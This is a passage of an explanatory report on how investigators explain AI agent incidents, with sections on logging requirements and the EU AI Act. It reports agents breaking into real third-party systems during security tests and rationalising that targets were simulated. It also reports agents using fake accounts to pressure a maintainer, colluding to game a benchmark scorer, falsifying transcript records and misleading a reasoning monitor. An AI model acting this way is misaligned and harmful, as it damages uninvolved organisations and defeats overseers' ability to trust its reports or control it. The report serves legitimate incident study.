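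A high quotient also shows only that the agent behaved as if it were pursuing the outcome. The PocketOS agent would score high for destroying production data if its policy made the deletion very likely, even if it believed the volume was part of the staging environment. To avoid this, the analyst would first need evidence that the agent held this mistaken belief, and would then have to build the belief into the model.

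## How have investigators explained real incidents?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It published an explanation within a week and a substantially different one six weeks later. Anthropic had the transcripts and the models, so it could restart the agents from any point and examine their activations. Crane, by contrast, could only question the agent that had deleted PocketOS's database.

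### The upload and the first explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve secret information called the flag. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

In one run of 1,881 actions, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. The package was meant for the exercise's fictional company, but 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The agent had reached the internet at about action 30 and settled on the upload between actions 60 and 69, but it had trouble opening an account and did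 not publish the package until about action 1,400.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the upload to a false belief. The agent had read that it had no internet access, so it took the real PyPI for part of the exercise. The post called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the agent) than to an alignment failure. It also quoted a passage that fits this explanation poorly. Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock said 2026.

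Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) listed two alignment failures as preliminary findings, and both remained in the full assessment of 9 September. The first is biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

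### Evidence for the second explanation

The agent's chain of thought is compatible with both explanations. Anthropic checked how the agent had described the results of its tool calls. The agent treated 72% of them as part of the simulation, didn't address whether they were real for 27%, and clearly called a result a sign of the real internet in three cases, or 1%. Three cases would be 1% of about 300, so these figures probably cover only part of the run. Five times the agent noted that its next step would work whether the network was real or simulated, though never while considering a harmful action. It also never tested systematically which was true. An agent sincerely convinced that the network was simulated might have done the same.

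To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result in isolation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real one. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the signs, but weaker evidence that it was biased, because the copies had not read a prompt that denied internet access and were asked the question directly. Even a careful reader who expects a simulation will discount some signs of a real system. But that expectation doesn't excuse everything, since the agent looked for cryptocurrency to pay its way, which few exercises would require.

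Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it settled on the upload | about 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | about 60% |
| By action 250 | about 15% |
| Actions 870 to 1,690, including publication | near 0% |
| After action 1,690 | about 40%, then 30% |

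The explanation therefore depends on which action is being explained. If asked when it committed to the plan, the agent would usually have admitted that the plan might affect real systems. More than 1,300 actions later, when it published the package, it would almost always have denied this. The last two changes in the table coincide with compactions, in which the software replaces older parts of a long context with a summary. The outside world was the same before and after each compaction, so the agent's answers depended heavily on the text in its context.

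The acknowledgement rates are less reliable than the trend. In another experiment, a similar question asked just before the agent committed to the plan produced an acknowledgement only 10% of the time. Wording also affected the answers. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, although the only new information was that someone had challenged it.

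The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from resampling the agent's actions with edited evidence. Anthropic restarted the agent at action 58, while it was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload, and let it continue for five turns. Anthropic added signs of a real internet to some versions of the transcript and signs of a simulation to others. At action 67, the signs of a real internet raised the share of continuations in which the agent wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the agent acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations whichever version it read. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, the agent should have attacked less often when it had more doubt.

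The agent's belief about whether the target was real still mattered. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore right that the agent would have held back from a target it knew to be real, but wrong to suggest that it went ahead only because it was sure the target was simulated. In one continuation, the agent wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

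The steady 45% rate can't show whether extra evidence would have made a difference in the original run. The rate of zero is more conclusive. If the agent had read the plain statement, this upload would almost certainly not have happened by that route.

Anthropic also tested whether the agent continued mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the agent never stopped. With it, the agent stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, 55% after one more turn, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

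These continuations all began from a transcript in which the agent was already heading towards the attack, so the earlier text may account for some of the misbehaviour. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the replies from outside systems.

Measurements inside the model weakly supported the same conclusion. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. A natural language autoencoder described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the agent had called it simulated. It also described 4% of the agent's reassuring answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. Anthropic notes that these descriptions may simply summarise the text, since the agent was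 writing an argument for carrying on. It treats all these results as inconclusive on their own.

Language models graded most of the outputs in all these experiments, and nobody could check every grade by hand, so Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions. It says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or internal measurements, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That preference is surprising, since relying on the chain of thought led to the July mistake. The chain of thought also misled a monitor, a separate model that reviews transcripts for reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

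### A stop that seldom happened again

In another incident, an unreleased research model lost access to its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens to consider whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic described stopping in this way as the behaviour it most wanted to see and said it fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, though it asked for more testing.

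The later tests did not support that optimism. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, let it take up to 10 actions, and counted how often it backed off:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details changed to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral thought inserted | 14% |
| Thought inserted that the situation was real | 100% |
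| Thought inserted that the internet was simulated | 0% |

The company's name contributed to the stop, because the model never stopped when the details looked fake. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since reliably distinguishing 5.5% from zero would take about 135 runs of each kind. But the model usually continued even when it saw the same name. The inserted thought had a much larger effect, so chance may have mattered mostly in whether the model wrote down that the company was real. Once it had, stopping was probably the normal next step. There may be no further reason why the thought occurred in this run and not in most of the others.

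How unlikely the stop was also depends on whether one means stopping at action 1,238 or stopping eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120, so it could have been unlikely to stop at action 1,238 but quite likely to stop eventually. If whatever kept it going persisted from one action to the next, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

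A single good outcome was therefore poor evidence of how the model usually behaves. Conversely, if an agent deletes a database and then behaves well in 20 reruns, the reruns suggest that the deletion was unlikely, but they don't rule out that the suspected cause contributed to it.

The model's conclusion that the internet was a replica was much less of a fluke, recurring in 75% of replays. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to a real network, while the original run had treated only 31% that way. The model admitted at least some bias every time it was asked. However, the published example of the question first accused it of treating one kind of evidence as decisive and explaining away the other, which makes its agreement less informative.

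A simple change to the instructions had a large effect. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every continuation within four turns of losing its target. In a fourth incident that Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

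### Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It wrote that the website and its users were real. When asked during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. It usually guessed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

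Anthropic tested this explanation by adding different kinds of evidence to the transcript. In the table, "reading" means viewing public pages or user data, and "attacking" means changing data, scanning the system or trying to get past its access controls.

| Evidence added | Reading only | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
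| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the agent already believed this, but evidence about permission had a large effect. The agent's own account and the experiment therefore both indicate that it acted on the assumption that it was authorised. This supports the July explanation better than the Mythos 5 case does, because Opus 4.7 did change course when its stated reason for continuing no longer held.

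The assumption was still careless. In replays, the agent considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, the agent conceded every time that it had no permission. It could have reached the same conclusion during the attack.

### What simulated replications add

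Anthropic also built new tests that reproduce features of the incidents. One model simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. One scenario was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope. Severe harm in this scenario included planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. In a second scenario, the agent could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

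| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The replications are strong evidence that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to actions like uploading the package, but weaker evidence about why it did so in the original incident. They are new runs in different environments, with another model steering toward a bad result. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

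The replications also differ from the incident in a central respect, because their surroundings really are simulated and a model that says so is right. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. The model may have reached these conclusions through the same biased reasoning, or it may have noticed that another language model had written the messages. Anthropic did not repeat its detailed analyses on these runs to find out.

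In the simulation, Opus 4.7 did severe harm less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, although it had attacked a real company four times. A low score in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how likely the model was to act as it did in its own incident.

Replaying the original Mythos 5 transcript gives a closer comparison because it keeps the context the same and changes only the model. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. However, the newer models were continuing actions they had not chosen, and they did so for only a single turn.

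### No root cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Its classifiers flagged mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The rate should have risen if training had rewarded this reasoning. In a small fraction of episodes, mostly tasks on mock websites, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that nothing was real. The websites were indeed fake, and Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

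Anthropic's best lead is that it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. It had also trained a version with those tasks, but staff found the released version more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls its choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midpoint with a wider set of such tasks, and the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The released model scored 4.1.

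The experiment supports the claim that more of this training would have reduced the bias. But most older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 (between 4.5 and 5.9) and still did far less harm in the capture-the-flag replications. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 did so much more harm than those models.

Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well in training without doing the task. In August, it reported that a model it had deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments was willing to attack simulated outside systems to complete a task. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it led to the upload.

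### The same model in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. AISI had given the agent internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration that Anthropic first blamed for its own incidents can't explain this one.

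Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the case for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. These findings closely match Anthropic's. The team did not build the model, but it belongs to the organisation that ran the test.

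Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Both figures can be right because misconduct of any kind was fairly unlikely at the start of a test, but by the chosen point the agent would usually begin this attack. Most of what remains to be explained is how the run reached that point.

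Anthropic has also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate its four incidents independently. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had access to internal systems and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's first report under the arrangement covered the pace of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* noted that this report was separate from the incident investigation. No METR findings on the four incidents were public by early December 2026.

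### Many agents acting together

In a larger incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

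According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for other runs that might reveal how it did this. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the attack grew partly out of a false belief.

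It is harder to explain why an agent did something in this incident. One agent found working credentials, another first managed to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and a third sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that traced back to this third agent. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack once it began. Removing any one agent would probably have changed little, so almost none of them would count as a cause under the but-for test. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers.

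METR could not check these explanations the way Anthropic had checked its own. The main model was an internal prototype that METR could not query, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either, so nobody could question the model about its actions or restart it without the message board. METR relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages. The messages are better evidence than private reasoning in one respect, because other agents read them and acted on them. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour, and could redact non-public information.

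The transcripts were also unreliable in places, because the agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, though the examples it saw were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people. There was so much text that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Their search missed some falsified commands, including those of the agent that had started the message board.

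## What must be recorded, and what explanation does the law require?

An investigator can test an explanation only if the surviving records allow it. METR, for example, could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face but could not rerun them. When a company that deploys an agent decides what to log and how long to keep it, the company determines much of what investigators can later test.

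### What each method needs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record an AI system generates in use. This includes the model's inputs, its reasoning and tool calls, tool replies, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Some methods also need data usually kept elsewhere, such as the model's weights or the permissions attached to a token.

| If this is missing | What is lost | What may still be possible |
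|---|---|---|
| Exact context before the action | Attribution over inputs and steps, resampling, measurements inside the model | Working out what the action did to outside systems |
| Model version | Any test on the model that acted | Reading the record, tests on a stand-in model |
| Sampling settings | Reliable estimates of how often the agent would do this | Comparing the model's own probabilities |
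| Random seeds or draws | Exact replay, a definite answer about what would have happened this time | Resampling, a range for the counterfactual |
| Tool results | Tracing a value to its source, restarting from later steps | Attribution up to the first gap |
| Full memory store | Testing which entry the agent would have retrieved instead | Deleting an entry that appears in the context |
| Permissions and the state of outside systems | Explaining why the action did harm | Explaining the agent's choice |
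| Token probabilities | Scoring a component without generating new text | Counting actions over many reruns |
| Weights | Gradients, probes, steering, attribution graphs | Methods that need only the model's outputs |

The recorded context must be the text the model received, which can differ from the conversation a user sees. Software may add instructions, insert memories, remove earlier reasoning or replace old steps with a summary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends separate logs for each part of the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. If that code cuts off an error message, the model never receives it, and a log of the tool's full output would be misleading.

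Sampling settings are easy to overlook. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the refund agent chose in a single draw at temperature 1, with a probability of 0.40 for a refund and 0.60 for no refund. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a refund would be

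0.40² / (0.40² + 0.60²) = 0.31

At temperature 0, the agent would always take the more probable option and never issue a refund. An analyst who turned off the randomness to make the replay repeatable might conclude that the agent could not have issued the refund.

An investigator still needs the model later even if the token probabilities were saved during the run, because those probabilities show how probable the action was in its actual context, but not how probable it would have been with the memory entry deleted. Activations don't need to be saved if someone keeps the weights and the exact text.

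The relevant records may be split among several companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that both the company deploying an agent and the providers of its tools keep logs, since the deployer's logs are better for understanding the agent and the providers' logs are better for understanding the tools' effects. At PocketOS, a log of the agent's context could help explain why it sent the command, while Railway's log could show what the command erased. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that companies also record how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after its use. A record of how the agent gained access would have been valuable at PocketOS, where the token came from a file unrelated to the task.

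These logs contain private data, so the paper suggests publishing redacted versions and keeping complete ones for investigators. But redaction can also remove the cause of an agent's action. One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack after recognising a real company's name. Nobody could have learned that the name mattered from a log with the name redacted, either by reading it or by rerunning the model on it.

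Storage periods are another constraint. According to the paper, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. The paper recommends longer storage where an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This seems sensible, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed for more than a month.

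### Why a hosted model rarely repeats a run

Even at temperature 0, a model that a company reaches over the internet can reply differently to the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,230, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,240.

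Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation to batch size, because the server's software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests it handles together. The server would produce the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a customer can't see or control what other customers send. In the lab's test, replies to a question about the physicist Richard Feynman first differed over his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

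In some models, the output can also depend on other customers' requests. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of subnetwork can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also run the same model on different chips and software. Keeping the random seed doesn't solve this, because it fixes the random draws but not the numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

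A company that runs an open model on its own machines has more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps results the same whatever the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, doing this lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, even with the faster of two versions. Du and Chen warn that simultaneous requests can still prevent an exact match in such modes, so their system reruns incidents one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

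On a hosted model, that leaves statistical replay, which means resampling from the recorded context and comparing rates. Rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, but it is unlikely to explain a fall in refunds from 40% to 3%. Du and Chen propose reporting a confidence interval for the change in risk, together with an action-match score for how closely the replays follow the recorded run. The score is useful because, if most replays soon diverge from the recorded run, the interval may describe runs of that general kind better than the one under investigation.

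Statistical replay also requires the model to be available. Providers retire old versions, and a customer who rented one has no copy of the weights. A successor is not a safe substitute, since Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 responded differently to the same transcript. A company that suspects an incident should therefore run its tests before the model is retired and keep the outputs.

### What should accompany an explanation

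Chaduvula and colleagues propose a standard bundle that they call the minimal explanation packet. It has three parts:

1. The explanation itself, such as a set of attribution scores or a summary of tool calls.
2. The evidence and context behind it, such as the user's request, the tools' inputs and outputs, retrieved documents, and changes to the agent's memory or plan.
3. Checks on its reliability.

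For an agent that books flights, the explanation would be a trace linking each stretch of reasoning to the action that followed. Chaduvula and colleagues want such traces to show where the agent's action differs from its stated intention. They would use rubric labels and replays to check whether the run is consistent.

The packet makes an explanation easier to dispute because it also gives the reader the evidence. But the checks proposed for agents are weak tests of faithfulness, since neither a replay nor a rubric label tests whether the supposed cause affected the action. A better check would remove that cause and resample the action. For the refund agent, the packet could state that the memory entry made the refund much more likely, attach the full context, and report the refund rates with and without the entry.

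*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* bases its recommendations on what investigators need. It recommends that every incident report include the exact model and system version, and that developers keep change logs so investigators can see whether a recent update introduced the problem. For serious incidents, it recommends secure access to the model and its scaffolding, on the developer's premises if necessary.

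The paper's main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public record doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A fix that labels emails as untrusted might work in the first case and fail in the second. The paper proposes using the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which happened. The reasoning may not be enough to tell, as Anthropic found when it relied on Mythos 5's stated beliefs, but with the email and prompts, someone could at least rerun the attack with different labels.

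### The duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I of the Act). The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, in fields that include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

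*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

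For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, sampling settings or random seeds. A company might therefore log every tool call and error, argue that it had complied, and still be unable to rerun any decision. A regulator could reply that the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that for an agent this must include the context in which it acted. The regulator's reading seems better for agents that make serious decisions, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

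Companies do not yet have to comply with the logging obligation, although Du and Chen write that it is already in force. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

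The amendment also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems and to retain data and documents. Such an order could produce a much fuller record than Article 12 does, but only if it comes before the company deletes its logs.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. Under the wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a claim has to meet several conditions:

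- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the AI system in its work, made the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This duty falls on the deployer rather than the model's developer, and the deployer may have the prompts but not the weights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

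It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls it the Act's only right for affected persons and says it starts on 2 August 2026. The Act was amended later, but the amendment sets no date for Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this general date still applies to provisions without a date of their own. However, the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. The right therefore probably has little or no practical effect before December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

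Most of the actions discussed here would fall outside the right in any case. Refunds for late parcels are not on the list. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume and made no decision about a person, so neither Crane nor the people who arrived to collect cars could use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into could not use it either. Article 86 applies much more clearly to an agent that rejects a job applicant.

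The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may apply to some decisions that Article 86 omits. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that use their personal data and significantly affect them. In case C-203/22, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that this explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

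### Would a score, a counterfactual or a trace be enough?

Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant, and the employer explains the decision with a set of Shapley values. These might help identify the main elements of the decision, but they don't show the agent's role in the procedure, such as whether a recruiter reviewed its choice. An applicant would also struggle to understand a score of 0.197 for "missing licence". And since two agents can have the same Shapley values but react differently when one input changes, the applicant can't tell from the scores alone whether getting the licence would have helped. In C-203/22 the court held that simply handing over a complex formula is not enough, and a bare list of scores seems open to much the same objection.

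A counterfactual explanation is more promising. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For an agent that acts partly at random, the employer would have to test this by rerunning the agent many times. If the agent rejects this application in 70% of reruns, and in 10% once the licence is added, then at least six in seven of those rejections would not have happened with the licence, because at most 10 of every 70 would remain. An employer can still pick a convenient counterfactual, such as the licence, and leave out an embarrassing one that involves an equally small change, such as a different age.

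A trace of the run can show the agent's role and whether anyone checked its work. But the court rejected a detailed description of every step as too hard to understand, which would rule out sending the applicant the whole log. The agent's own summary would be shorter, but the court required the principles "actually applied", and a summary that merely sounds right doesn't meet that standard. The best explanation would probably combine a short account of the procedure, taken from the log, with one or two tested counterfactuals.

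Lawyers and consumer groups differ on how much Article 86 will achieve. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's guide for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains an equivalent.

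Article 86 can be read more narrowly than BEUC reads it. It requires the deployer to explain the main elements of its decision, but doesn't expressly require an account of how the model reached its output. An employer could say that the agent ranked the applicants, that a recruiter rejected everyone below the top 20, and that this applicant came 34th. That might accurately describe the agent's role and the main elements of the recruiter's decision. But the applicant still wouldn't know why the agent ranked them 34th, which they would need to know to challenge the ranking.
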